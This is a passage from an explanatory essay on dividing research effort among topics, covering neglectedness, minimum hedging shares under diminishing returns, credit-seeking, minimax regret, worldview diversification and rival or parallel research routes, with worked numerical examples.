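The mistake is larger for a group. If ten newcomers each divided their time in the ideal proportions, B would have the equivalent of 2.9 people out of 110, still far fewer than its ideal number of 10. If they instead chose one after another, and each joined the topic where one more person would add more value, eight would join B and two would join A, giving the field the ideal division. Newcomers should therefore aim to bring each topic up to its ideal number.

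Filling the gap is harder when people choose at the same time. If thirty newcomers all notice that B is short of people and join it, B will have 32 people when it should have about 12. Only about ten of them should join B. They can agree on who goes or, if they can't communicate, each can join B with a probability of about one third. 80,000 Hours calls choosing as a group the portfolio approach, in which people work out the ideal allocation, which way the current one should move, and where each person has a comparative advantage.

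Comparative advantage can outweigh the gap. Someone five times as productive on A as on B should work on A, since 5 is slightly more than the gap of 4.9. 80,000 Hours thinks that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so comparative advantage will sometimes be large enough. But it warns that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they can become about a new problem.

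### Whether credit divides scientists well

Nobody plans most of science, so the division of research effort depends on what scientists want. The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* quotes his example, set in April 1787, when chemists still disagreed about whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston. An experiment by Lavoisier shifts the support for the two theories to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for his own. If each chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all change sides on hearing the news. Each of them is rational, but Kitcher argued that a community that wants to reach the truth should keep some people on the other theory.

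In Kitcher's model, the desire for credit can improve how scientists divide themselves among projects. A scientist who mostly wants to make the discovery personally has a reason to join the less crowded project, even if it is less likely to succeed. Michael Strevens extended this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this encourages scientists to divide themselves among projects in a way that benefits society, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

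The models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how the chance of success depends on that number. Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models were not robust enough to show that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) adds that institutions inside and outside science may also play a major role, and that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice.

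Even with perfect information, researchers who seek credit usually divide themselves badly among topics, because each person who joins a topic takes part of the credit from those already there. Suppose A and B start with one year of work each, so x more years add a benefit of ln(1 + x) on A and 0.1 × ln(1 + x) on B. A hundred researchers each have one year to spend, and those on the same topic share the credit for its benefit equally. If everyone joined the topic with the higher weight, B would get nobody. Researchers who want credit will move until the average benefit per person is the same on both topics, which happens with about 97 people on A and 3 on B. The total benefit is highest when one more person would add the same amount on either topic, which happens with about 92 on A and 8 on B. Seeking credit therefore spreads people out, as Kitcher expected, but B gets only about a third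 of the people it should have.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study this crowding in markets for research and development. In their simplest example, two researchers choose between two problems. One researcher solves a given problem with probability p, and two working together solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p. Suppose p is 3/8, q is 1/2, and the better problem is worth 2 and the other 1. If the researchers work on different problems, the expected total value is 3/8 × 3, or 1.125. If both work on the better problem, it is only 1. But each researcher expects 0.5 from sharing the better problem and only 0.375 from working alone on the other, so both choose the better problem.

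Competition causes a further loss when problems last more than one period. An unsolved good problem is still available next year, so society loses less by leaving it for now, but a competing researcher ignores this because someone else may solve it first. Hopenhayn and Squintani give a case with the same p and q where the better problem is worth 3. Over one period, putting both researchers on that problem is as good as splitting them. Over two periods, splitting them gives a higher expected total (2.55 against 2.50), but competing researchers still both start on the better problem.

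Their full model has many research lines, a few of them very valuable. Lines below a certain value should get no researchers, much as in water-filling. Above the cut-off, the ideal number of researchers grows roughly with the square root of a line's value, while the number under competition grows in proportion to how far the value exceeds the cut-off. A line worth nine times its cut-off should ideally get twice as many researchers as one worth four times its cut-off, but under competition it gets 2.7 times as many. The best allocation can produce up to about 20% more value than the competitive one, even when researchers never change lines. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses that arise when researchers do change lines could be far larger.

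Their result depends on how returns change as more researchers join a line. Competition is biased towards "hot" lines, those with high expected returns, if a 1% increase in researchers raises the chance of discovery by a smaller percentage on a crowded line than on an uncrowded one. This is true of logarithmic returns but not of square-root returns, for which the competitive division is the best one. Wagner-Döbler found roughly square-root returns in the early phases of disciplines, so crowding may do less damage there. The bias also disappears if people can change lines at no cost and never get in one another's way. Everyone should then work on the best problem until someone solves it, and move on to the next.

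Patents don't solve the problem, because they reward solutions, and the missing rights are rights to work on a problem before it is solved. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants, prizes or tax incentives for the less profitable lines of research, which a government could pay for partly with charges on patent profits. A donor or research council therefore has a reason to fund B even when researchers prefer A, provided it can judge B's weight reasonably well.

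### When neglectedness misleads

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists three definitions of neglectedness in use. A topic may be called neglected because more resources would support further promising work, because the person assessing it cares about it much more than society does, or because few people or dollars are going to it. Only the first is close to marginal value. Oesterheld regards the other two as proxies for marginal value, and argues that they are hard to translate into it because diminishing returns vary in scale and shape.

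How quickly the value of further work falls can depend heavily on the size of the topic. Suppose the first year of work on either of two topics is worth 1, and the marginal value after x years is 1/(1 + x/c), where c measures how much there is to do. After 98 years of work, the next year is worth 91% less than the first if c is 10, but only 9% less if c is 1,000. The same number of researchers can therefore crowd a small topic but not a large one. *Against neglectedness* illustrates this with global governance, where there is orders of magnitude more to do than in eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. A planner who judges crowding by effort needs at least a rough idea of the topic's size.

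#### A topic may be neglected for good reason

In a well-run field, the small topics are small because they deserve little effort. If A has 91 people and B has 9, their marginal values are almost equal, so a newcomer gains nothing by choosing B just because it has fewer people. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues more generally that if resources were allocated to topics at random, diminishing returns would make neglectedness a strong guide to marginal value. It becomes a weaker guide the more informed other people are and the more they share one's values.

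Other people's choices can be evidence of B's weight. If the 98 people on A and 2 on B were optimally divided, B's weight would be about 2% of A's. Someone who independently estimated 10% might settle on something in between, such as 4.5%, the geometric mean of the two. The next person would then be 2.2 times as valuable on B as on A, instead of 4.9 times, and only the first two or three newcomers should go to B. How far to move towards the field's implied 2% depends on whether its members have thought about B. If they work on A because their supervisors did, or because A brings more credit, their choice is weak evidence of B's weight.

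80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, but thinks bad reasons are common. One is a difference in values. If other people have balanced their effort according to their own values, and someone cares ten times as much about one topic as they do, the next year of work on it is worth ten times as much by that person's standards. This advantage can persist even when everyone is well informed. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to the interests of future generations, which it thinks society greatly undervalues.

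#### Others may withdraw

A newcomer to B may take a grant or position that someone else would have used, or lead a funder to conclude that B now has enough people. 80,000 Hours recommends asking how likely it is that someone else would step in. The value of joining B also depends on where the displaced people go. In the example, if each newcomer to B displaced half a person on average and the displaced people moved to A, joining B would be worth 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.010, or about 0.030, still three times the value of joining A. If the displaced people left the field altogether, joining B would be worth 0.025. B would lose its advantage only if they left and each newcomer displaced at least about 0.8 of a person.

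If displacement is complete and everyone displaced goes to A, the newcomer has in effect added a person to A. The newcomer's choice of topic then makes no difference, because others will restore the same division. This objection is strongest in small fields with a few attentive funders, who can adjust to one person's choice. People can also respond in the opposite way, by joining B once someone has shown that work on it is possible.

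#### Some topics need a minimum scale

The first people on a topic often achieve little. The writer saulius came to this view in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) after looking at overlooked animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish sold as bait. They have no earlier knowledge to build on, a new organization consists entirely of beginners, and supporters have to learn that the problem exists. In a discussion that saulius quotes, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes returns as an S-shaped curve, rising at first while people work out where they can contribute. He concludes that a group shouldn't spread itself too thinly.

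Suppose nobody works on topic C, which has the same 10% survival probability and value as B but needs more than five researchers to produce anything. Each researcher after the fifth counts as in the earlier examples, so n people produce a benefit of 0.1 × ln(1 + n − 5) when n is at least five. Five people would produce nothing on C but could add 0.05 on A. Six people would produce slightly more on C than on A, and ten would produce almost twice as much. A single person should therefore join C only if they have good reason to expect at least five others to join. A funder who can hire ten people at once may be able to solve this coordination problem.

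80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns may occur at very small scales, but are more likely within organizations than across whole problem areas. It also thinks early work has extra value because it may show that a problem is easier than people supposed. Saulius agrees that this information can be worth more than the effort of setting up, and calls the objection minor. Setting up may also take less effort where people and methods from an old topic can be used in the new one.

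The same objection can apply at a much larger scale. Donny Feng argues that solar energy has followed an S-shaped curve. Worldwide investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. So a heavily funded technology can have plenty of room to grow, but showing that the next billion dollars will do more good than the last would require evidence about marginal costs and benefits.

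*Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant for problems where nothing is worth much until the last piece is in place, such as developing a vaccine. Its reasoning is that if the total work required is fixed, someone has to do all of it, so every contribution is worth the same. This is right if people know how much work the problem needs and will certainly finish it. When the difficulty is unknown, Cotton-Barratt's single-problem model applies instead, and returns still diminish in expectation.

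## The minimum hedging share

The hedging share is the share of total effort that goes to a topic that will probably become obsolete. The minimum hedging share is the smallest share that is optimal for at least one survival probability the planner considers reasonable. For example, a planner who can't settle on a survival probability for topic B may still be confident that it is at least 10%. Under logarithmic returns, that is enough to set a lower limit on B's share.

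### Deriving the bound

Suppose a field has n topics that would be equally valuable if needed. The proportional rule gives B a share equal to its own survival probability divided by the sum of all the survival probabilities. This fraction is smallest when B's probability takes its lowest reasonable value, s, and the other n − 1 topics are certain to be needed. So

B's share ≥ s / (s + n − 1).

With two topics and an s of 10%, B's share is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. With ten topics, it is 0.1/9.1, or 1.1%. If some of the other topics are doubtful too, B should get more. For example, if A's survival probability were 80% in the two-topic case, B's share would be 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

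The limit falls from 9% to 1.1% because a field with ten equal topics has nine times as much certain work to do. But if someone splits A into nine subtopics that are each worth a ninth as much as B, the certain work is still worth 1 in total, so B should still get 9%. When values differ, the limit is s × v / (s × v + V), where v is B's value if needed and V is the combined value of the other topics.

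The bound guarantees a topic some effort only if s has a lower limit above zero. If the lowest reasonable probability is 1%, the minimum share with two topics is 1%, and if it is 0.1%, the minimum share is 0.1%. If a planner thinks B might have no chance of being needed, the minimum is zero, so the formula doesn't prove that every doubtful topic deserves some work. It is most useful when people disagree about a topic's prospects but agree on a lower limit. If one researcher says 10% and another says 60%, both should accept that B deserves at least 9% of the total effort, including work that others have already done.

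### How the floor depends on curvature

Suppose the marginal value of effort x on a topic falls in proportion to 1/x^η, where η is the curvature. Total value then grows linearly with effort when η is 0 and logarithmically when η is 1. Doubling the effort on a topic divides its marginal value by about 1.4 when η is 0.5, by 2 when it is 1 and by 4 when it is 2.

If A has weight w_A and gets a years, and B has weight w_B and gets b years, their marginal values are equal when w_A/a^η = w_B/b^η. Rearranging gives

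b/a = (w_B/w_A)^(1/η).

Each topic's share is therefore proportional to its weight^(1/η). The table shows B's share when A is certain to be needed and the two topics are equally valuable.

| B's survival probability | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 41% |

*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) derives the corresponding rule for horse races. It replaces Kelly's logarithm with a family of criteria that depend on a number β, which plays the role of 1 − η. The gambler should bet something on every horse when β is below 1, and everything on one horse when β is 1 or more. So under any power law with diminishing returns, every research topic with a positive weight gets some effort, though the amount may be tiny.

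In their formula, the odds, which correspond to productivity in research, also affect the bets unless β is zero. If new equipment doubles the work each person on B can do, B's share rises from 1% to 2% when η is 0.5 but falls from 24% to 18% when η is 2. In the second case, the extra productivity uses up B's easy problems so quickly that some of its researchers would be more useful on A.

The evidence doesn't settle which η to use. Peirce's formula implies an η between 1.5 and 2, but the square-root law that Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines has an η of 0.5. Doubtful topics are often young, so the logarithm may not give a cautious answer. If every η from 0.5 to 2 is plausible and s is at least 10%, the minimum hedging share is 1%.

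### The infinite penalty for doing nothing

One objection to the bound is that B gets some effort only because the logarithm imposes an infinite penalty for giving it none, and no real field would face such a penalty.

The objection is right about the infinite penalty. When η is 0.5, putting everything on A wastes only 1% of the budget. But the power law still makes the first moment of work on B infinitely productive, so a fair test has to remove that feature too. One way is to replace ln(x) with ln(1 + x/k), which gives zero benefit for zero work. Marginal value is then proportional to 1/(k + x), which falls slowly for the first k years and then approaches the logarithmic pattern.

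Suppose the field has 100 researcher-years and k is one year. B should then get 8.3 years, compared with 9.1 under the pure logarithm. A field that worked only on A would need 15 more researcher-years to do as well. If k is ten years, B should get only 0.9 years, and the hedge is worth about 16 days of extra work on A. If k is more than about eleven years, B should get nothing.

So the hedge doesn't depend on the infinite penalty, but it does depend on returns falling far enough, as in the opening example. B is worth some effort only if its survival probability is above about 1% when k is one year, or about 9% when k is ten years. Cotton-Barratt warns in *Areas of endeavour* that the logarithmic approximation can break down towards the beginning or end of a field. The beginning matters most for a hedge, because a small share of the effort may never take a topic past that stage.

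### When a topic runs out

Some topics have a limited amount to discover. If researchers find a fixed percentage of what remains with each year of work, the benefit of x years is 1 − e^(−x/c). After c years, they have found 63% of the total. The low apples in Cunningham and Shetty's model follow this curve when only AI agents pick them.

Marginal value is now proportional to e^(−x/c). With a survival probability of 10% for B, the best plan satisfies e^(−a/c) = 0.1 × e^(−b/c), so

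a − b = c × ln(10), or about 2.3c.

The first 2.3c years of the budget should go to A, and every further year should be split equally between A and B. When c is 20 years, B gets nothing from a budget of 46 years, 27 years from a budget of 100, and 477 years from a budget of 1,000. B's share approaches half as the budget grows, but by then both topics are almost exhausted and the field should be looking for a third.

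The same curve appears in search theory, which studies how to divide limited effort when looking for, say, a missing submarine. Suppose the submarine is ten times as likely to be in one area as in another. Searchers should start with the likelier area. If they have found nothing after 2.3c hours, the submarine is equally likely to be in either area, and they should divide their remaining time between the two. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the curve fairly realistic in many military applications but a poor fit in others, and extended the theory.

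The minimum hedging share therefore depends on the size of the field when returns saturate. A small field may be right to ignore a topic that a field ten times larger should put some effort into.

### When a small hedge achieves nothing

*Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) argues that research often has S-shaped returns, which rise before they diminish, because a very small investment has almost no chance of producing a sophisticated invention. It cites data on 4,274 lines of business, in which the probability of obtaining any patent followed an S-shaped curve as research spending increased.

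In an earlier version of the paper, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007) prove that a sufficiently small budget should all go to one project. The budget is small enough if every project's average benefit per dollar would still be rising when that project received all of it. Dividing the budget gives each project less money and therefore a lower average benefit, so no division can beat funding only the project whose average would be highest with the whole budget.

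For example, suppose x years on a topic produce a benefit of x²/(x² + 400) if it is needed. The first year is worth only 0.0025, but twenty years produce half of the maximum benefit. With 100 researcher-years and a survival probability of 10% for B, the results are as follows:

| Years on B | Years on A | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.9615 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.9610 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.9614 |
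| 10 | 90 | 0.9729 |
| 26 | 74 | 0.9948 |

Spending up to three years on B is worse than spending none, but the best plan gives it 26 years, almost three times its share under logarithmic returns. A planner who finds that a small hedge doesn't help may therefore wrongly conclude that a larger one wouldn't either. B should get nothing if the budget is 73 years, but almost 15 years if it is 74.

When projects differ in scale, the best plan can change direction several times as the budget grows. In an example from Bobtcheff and colleagues, a small project first gets all the money, then shares it with a large one, then gets none, and finally gets some again.

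A percentage floor can be misleading. In a field with ten topics and 100 researcher-years, a 1.1% share is about thirteen months of one person's time, which may be too little to achieve anything. A field with several topics at shares this small should choose a few of them and fund each one well enough to make progress.

### The cost of a wrong probability

A floor might also protect a field against its own bad estimates. To judge how well, a planner needs to know how much different errors reduce returns. Under logarithmic returns, the loss is again equivalent to multiplying the budget by e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) between the ideal and actual shares.

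Suppose B's survival probability is really 50%, but the planner believes it is 10%. The ideal shares are 67% for A and 33% for B, while the planner chooses 91% and 9%. Then

D = 0.667 × ln(0.667/0.909) + 0.333 × ln(0.333/0.091) = 0.226,

which wastes the equivalent of 20% of the budget. If the planner believes 50% when the truth is 10%, D is 0.164 and the waste is 15%.

| The two probabilities | Waste from believing the lower when the higher is true | Waste from believing the higher when the lower is true |
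|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 1% and 10% | 12% | 6% |
| 1% and 50% | 60% | 30% |

In each pair, underestimating the probability that B will be needed loses more than overestimating it. The difference is even larger when measured in units of benefit, because there is more benefit to lose when B is likely to be needed. For 10% and 50%, the underestimate loses 0.34 and the overestimate loses 0.18, on a scale where doubling the work on A adds 0.69.

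This asymmetry gives some support for a minimum share. Suppose a planner's most likely estimate for B is 1%, but the right figure could be 50%. Giving B 9% instead of 1% wastes 6% of the budget if the low estimate is right, but reduces the waste from 60% to 20% if the high one is right. The 9% share has the higher expected benefit if the chance that 50% is right is above about 6%.

However, the support is weaker than the table suggests. When the true probability is fixed at 10%, giving B twice its ideal share wastes more than giving it half. The table is asymmetric because each row compares two situations, and B is more valuable in one of them. The asymmetry also depends on the curve. Bleuler and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence replaces relative entropy when β isn't zero. At a curvature of 0.5, this divergence is symmetric, so mistaking 10% for 50% wastes 13% of the budget, as does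 mistaking 50% for 10%.

Floors also waste more effort when a field has many doubtful topics. If A is certain to be needed and ten other topics each have a 1% chance, treating each of the ten as if it had a 10% chance takes half of the effort away from A, when 9% would have been enough. This wastes 32% of the budget, compared with 6% when there is only one such topic.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

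A planner who maximizes expected value needs only the mean of s. The expected benefit of b years on B is s × v × ln(b), and averaging over several possible values of s gives the same result as using their average. If s is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the mean is 30% and B should get 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The planner should average the probabilities before calculating a share, because averaging the two ideal shares would give only 21%. (If B would also be more valuable in the cases where it is more likely to survive, the planner has to average s × v.)

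The mean already fully accounts for the asymmetry, so a planner who uses it correctly has no reason to add a safety margin. The usual mistake is to use the most likely value instead. If a planner thinks s has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 50%, the mean is 5.9%, and B should get 5.6% of the effort, not 1%.

The mean is no longer enough if the planner will learn more before spending all the effort. Suppose the field will discover after 50 of its 100 years whether s is 10% or 50%. B's ideal total will then be either 9 or 33 years. The field can still reach either total if it has spent between 0 and 9 years on B by that point, so it loses nothing by leaving B alone at first. This assumes that later years are as useful as earlier ones and that researchers can change topics. A topic that takes a long time to get started may need its hedge before the uncertainty is resolved.

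Some planners may feel unable to assign s a mean. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses two rules for this situation, which economists call ambiguity. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action's outcome falls short of the best achievable outcome in the true state of the world.

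If progress on B is never harmful, the worst case for a planner is that s takes its lowest value. Maximin therefore gives B the minimum hedging share, which is 9% when s lies between 10% and 50%. Minimax regret balances the regret from giving B too little if s is 50% against the regret from giving it too much if s is 10%. This gives B 21%, where both regrets are 0.059. The midpoint of the range corresponds to a share of 23%, for which regret would be 0.074 if s were 10% and 0.041 if s were 50%.

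| Range of possible s | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value, using the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 9% | 21% | 23% |
| 0% to 10% | 0% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 0% to 50% | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% | 25% | 33% |

Minimax regret gives B a minimum share of effort even when s might be zero, where the bound gives none. But that minimum depends heavily on the highest probability the planner allows. Raising this limit from 10% to 50% increases B's share from 3.5% to 15%, even if hardly anyone believes the higher figure. Minimax regret doesn't use the planner's knowledge that a probability of 50% is very unlikely.

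### Manski's diversified treatment

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, recommends diversification for a reason other than diminishing returns. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that infects a whole community. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community will certainly save half. When the treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same under every division, so expected value gives no reason to split the community.

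Manski uses minimax regret to choose a division. Suppose an established treatment has a known value W, and a new one has a value somewhere between L and U. If a fraction b of patients gets the new treatment, the largest regret is (U − W) × (1 − b) if the new treatment is better and (W − L) × b if it is worse. Making these equal gives

b = (U − W) / (U − L).

Manski's argument assumes constant returns, meaning that each additional patient benefits as much as the last. In the running example, the formula gives B no effort, because a year on A is worth 1 and a year on B is worth only between 0.1 and 0.5. If B were worth three times as much when needed, a year on it would be worth between 0.3 and 1.5, and the formula would give B 42% of the effort. Maximizing expected value under constant returns would still give B nothing if its expected value were the midpoint, 0.9, since that is less than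 1. Manski's argument therefore requires some chance that B is the better topic, whereas the argument from diminishing returns applies even when everyone agrees that A is better. The two arguments can also be combined. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski 2009) shows that minimax regret still divides patients between treatments in many problems where benefits aren't proportional to the number treated.

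Diversifying can also produce information. In one of Manski's examples, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under an existing curriculum, and the average for a new programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to the new programme. A year later, 90% of them have completed their first year, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the fraction to 40%. The fraction then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the new programme's pupils turn out to complete an average of 3.1 years.

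Research on B can similarly reveal how difficult B is. It usually provides much less evidence about whether B will become obsolete, because that depends on work elsewhere. Someone studying vacuum tubes would not have learned from the tubes that transistors were about to replace them.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, an online essay, summarizes a related result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that an equal split comes close to maximizing the minimum expected value when all the options are highly and similarly ambiguous. In the running example, however, maximin gives B much less than half because only B's value is in doubt.

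### Worldview diversification

Philanthropists face a similar choice when they are unsure which kinds of work do the most good. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divides its money among several worldviews, meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving. For example, someone who values a year of a chicken's life as much as a year of a human's would conclude that campaigns against cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a morally relevant way would conclude that the campaigns do no good.

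He argues partly from diminishing returns. For causes like farm animal welfare, he guessed that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting all the money into it achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while an equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. His guess corresponds to a curvature of about 0.7, for which the best plan gives 53% to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the others, achieving 15.7 units.

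Karnofsky adds that this argument works only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected values. By his figures, if the leading worldview were 100 times as good as each of the others, rather than five times, each of the others should get only about 0.14% of the money. Someone who accepts the chicken comparison at face value therefore can't justify a large global health programme with this argument.

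His other reasons don't depend on the curve. One is that people with different values, negotiating before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with far more money should support the others' causes too. Another is that hiring staff in many areas makes it easier for the organization to change direction later. This flexibility can justify more work on a doubtful topic than its survival probability alone would, particularly if experienced people would be hard to find later.

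Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts diminishing returns second. Its strongest argument is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. A planner can calculate a hedging share for B because the value of progress on A and on B can be measured in the same units. Without such units, the planner has no weight to put into the formula for a worldview, and the bound doesn't apply. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that the result won't maximize impact by any single standard.

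## When topics are rival routes to one goal

If A and B are rival topics, meaning two ways of reaching the same goal, success on A removes the need for B, so B's survival probability falls as A gets more effort. The shares calculated so far don't account for this, because they are based on survival probabilities that stay the same however the field divides its effort.

### Topics that become obsolete together

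The same later work can make several topics unnecessary even if they aren't rivals. As long as the benefits of progress on each topic add up, the fact that the risk is shared doesn't change the best way to divide effort among them.

The common cause does make the result riskier. Suppose ten topics each have a 10% chance of being needed. The standard deviation of the number needed is about 0.9 if the topics are independent, but 3 if a single general method would replace them all. Buzzacchi (2022) argues in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* that this extra risk may not matter much to a public funder, because granting agencies provide public goods and aren't necessarily averse to risk, and that even if they are, no single agency has to diversify on its own. With rival topics, however, a common cause of failure also changes the expected benefit.

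### Two routes and 20 researcher-years

Suppose two independent routes lead to the same goal and a field has 20 researcher-years to divide between them. If it spends x years on A and y years on B, the chances of success are

p_A = 0.2 × ln(1 + x) and p_B = 0.1 × ln(1 + y).

With all 20 years, A would have a 61% chance of success and B a 30% chance.

If the two successes were equally valuable and their values added, the field would maximize p_A + p_B. The marginal values are equal when 0.2/(1 + x) = 0.1/(1 + y), so 1 + x must be twice 1 + y. B then gets 6.3 years, or 32%.

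If either success is enough, the field wants to maximize the chance that at least one route works:

1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) = p_A + p_B − p_A × p_B.

The last term is the chance that both succeed, in which case the second success is worth nothing. A year on B now helps only if A fails, so B's survival probability is 1 − p_A. Similarly, A's is 1 − p_B. The best division satisfies

(1 − p_B) × 0.2/(1 + x) = (1 − p_A) × 0.1/(1 + y).

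Solving this numerically gives 16.6 years for A and 3.4 for B, so B's share falls to 17%. With this split, A has a 57% chance of success, so B has only a 43% chance of still being needed.

The field then has a 63.7% chance of reaching its goal. The chance would fall to 62.9% if the field ignored the rivalry and gave B 32% of its effort, and to 60.9% if it put everything into A. In this example, leaving out the weaker route reduces the chance more than giving it too much effort does.

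Rivalry also makes the best share depend on the budget:

| Researcher-years available | B's share if values add | B's share if either success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 18% |
| 20 | 32% | 17% |
| 50 | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 33% | 4% |

A larger budget makes A so likely to succeed that the field will rarely need B. As the budget grows from 50 to 100 years, B gets not only a smaller share but also fewer years, 3.9 instead of 5.6. But this depends on A's chance of success continuing to rise with effort until it reaches 100%, at about 147 years, and few real routes are that reliable.

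### Dead ends and shared failures

Suppose there is a 20% chance that A is a dead end that no amount of work can fix, and that the original formula holds otherwise. A's overall chance of success is then 0.16 × ln(1 + x). B's share of 20 years rises from 17% to 28%, and its share of 100 years rises from 4% to 21%. B's share rises more with the larger budget because extra work on A can no longer reduce B's survival probability below 20%. If the chance of a dead end is 50%, A and B are equally promising and the field should split its effort evenly.

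A hedge is less useful if both routes can fail for the same reason, such as a false theory they both depend on. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases, but each route's overall chance of success is the same as in the original example. All the successes must then come from the other 80% of cases, where A's chance is 0.25 × ln(1 + x) and B's is 0.125 × ln(1 + y). The routes succeed together more often, so B's share of 20 years falls to 9%. If the common failure instead reduces both original chances by a fifth, B's share stays at 17%, because no division of effort helps in the cases where both routes fail.

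At the opposite extreme, a problem has only one right approach. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that this sometimes happens in basic research, where nobody knows in advance which approach is right. Two routes then never both succeed, so p_A × p_B disappears from the formula and the best division is the same as if the values added. In the table, each route has the same overall chance of success in every row.

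| How the two routes are related | B's share of 20 years |
|---|---|
| Only one can be right | 32% |
| They are independent | 17% |
| Both fail for the same reason in 20% of cases | 9% |
| B works only in cases where A also works | 0% |

Funders who judge proposals separately will miss these differences. According to Buzzacchi, granting agencies usually rank proposals one by one and fund them in order until the money runs out. Suppose the two highest-ranked proposals each have a 50% chance of solving a problem but depend on the same assumption, so they will succeed or fail together. Funding both gives a 50% chance of a solution. Funding one of them plus an independent proposal with a 30% chance of success raises that to 65%.

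### When to develop several designs at once

Economists first studied rival routes in military development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should work on several designs for the same purpose. He found the case for doing so clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when it is very uncertain which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

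A calculation shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the eventual cost of each design follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million, and that building a prototype reveals the cost. The Air Force will then choose the cheapest design. With two prototypes instead of one, the expected cost falls by $11.3 million. A third saves another $5.6 million, a fourth $3.7 million and a fifth $2.7 million. If each prototype costs $3 million, the Air Force should build four. If each costs $10 million, it should build two. If the standard deviation is only $4 million, a second $3 million prototype would save just $2.3 million, so the Air Force should build only one.

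The calculation assumes that the prototypes show which route to choose before most of the money is spent. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* likewise recommends parallel work when early development can greatly reduce the uncertainty. It adds that developing several systems completely may even be worthwhile, with the production contract going to the one with the best combination of performance and cost. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), a later study of actual projects, finds that parallel work can provide better information for a decision, keep options open and hedge against an unsatisfactory outcome.

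If there is time to try projects one after another, the field can stop as soon as it has a good enough result. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for the order in which to try them. His model assumes that the projects are independent, that the searcher knows each one's cost and possible results, and that only the best result will be used. Leaving aside the cost of delay, each project has a reservation value z, which satisfies

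cost of trying the project = expected amount by which its result exceeds z.

The searcher should try the project with the highest z first, and stop once the best result so far is at least as good as every remaining z.

For example, project C costs 20 and has a 90% chance of a result worth 60. Project D costs 30 and has a 20% chance of a result worth 300. C is better on its own, with an expected profit of 34 compared with 30 for D. But D's reservation value is 150 and C's is only about 38, so D should come first. Starting with D gives an expected profit of 57.2, because C is still available if D fails and unnecessary if D succeeds. Starting with C gives 53.2, because D is still worth trying even if C succeeds.

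Weitzman's rule therefore favours projects with a small chance of a very good result. Mandler (2011) finds that scientists who choose the projects with the highest expected value may instead prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines of research that would ultimately produce more value. New lines can generate more spin-off projects, and their greater risk makes valuable spin-offs more likely.

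### Why competitors choose similar routes

Dasgupta and Maskin compared the routes that competing research teams choose with those that would be best for society. In their model, each of two teams chooses a project on a line, where projects closer together have more similar results. Projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produced it gets the whole reward.

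Under these assumptions, the teams choose projects that are too similar. A team that moves to a more unusual project increases the chance that its rival will succeed when it fails. That benefit goes to society rather than to the team, so the team has too little reason to pay the extra cost. Dasgupta and Maskin get the same result in a version where projects either succeed or fail and unusual ones are less likely to succeed.

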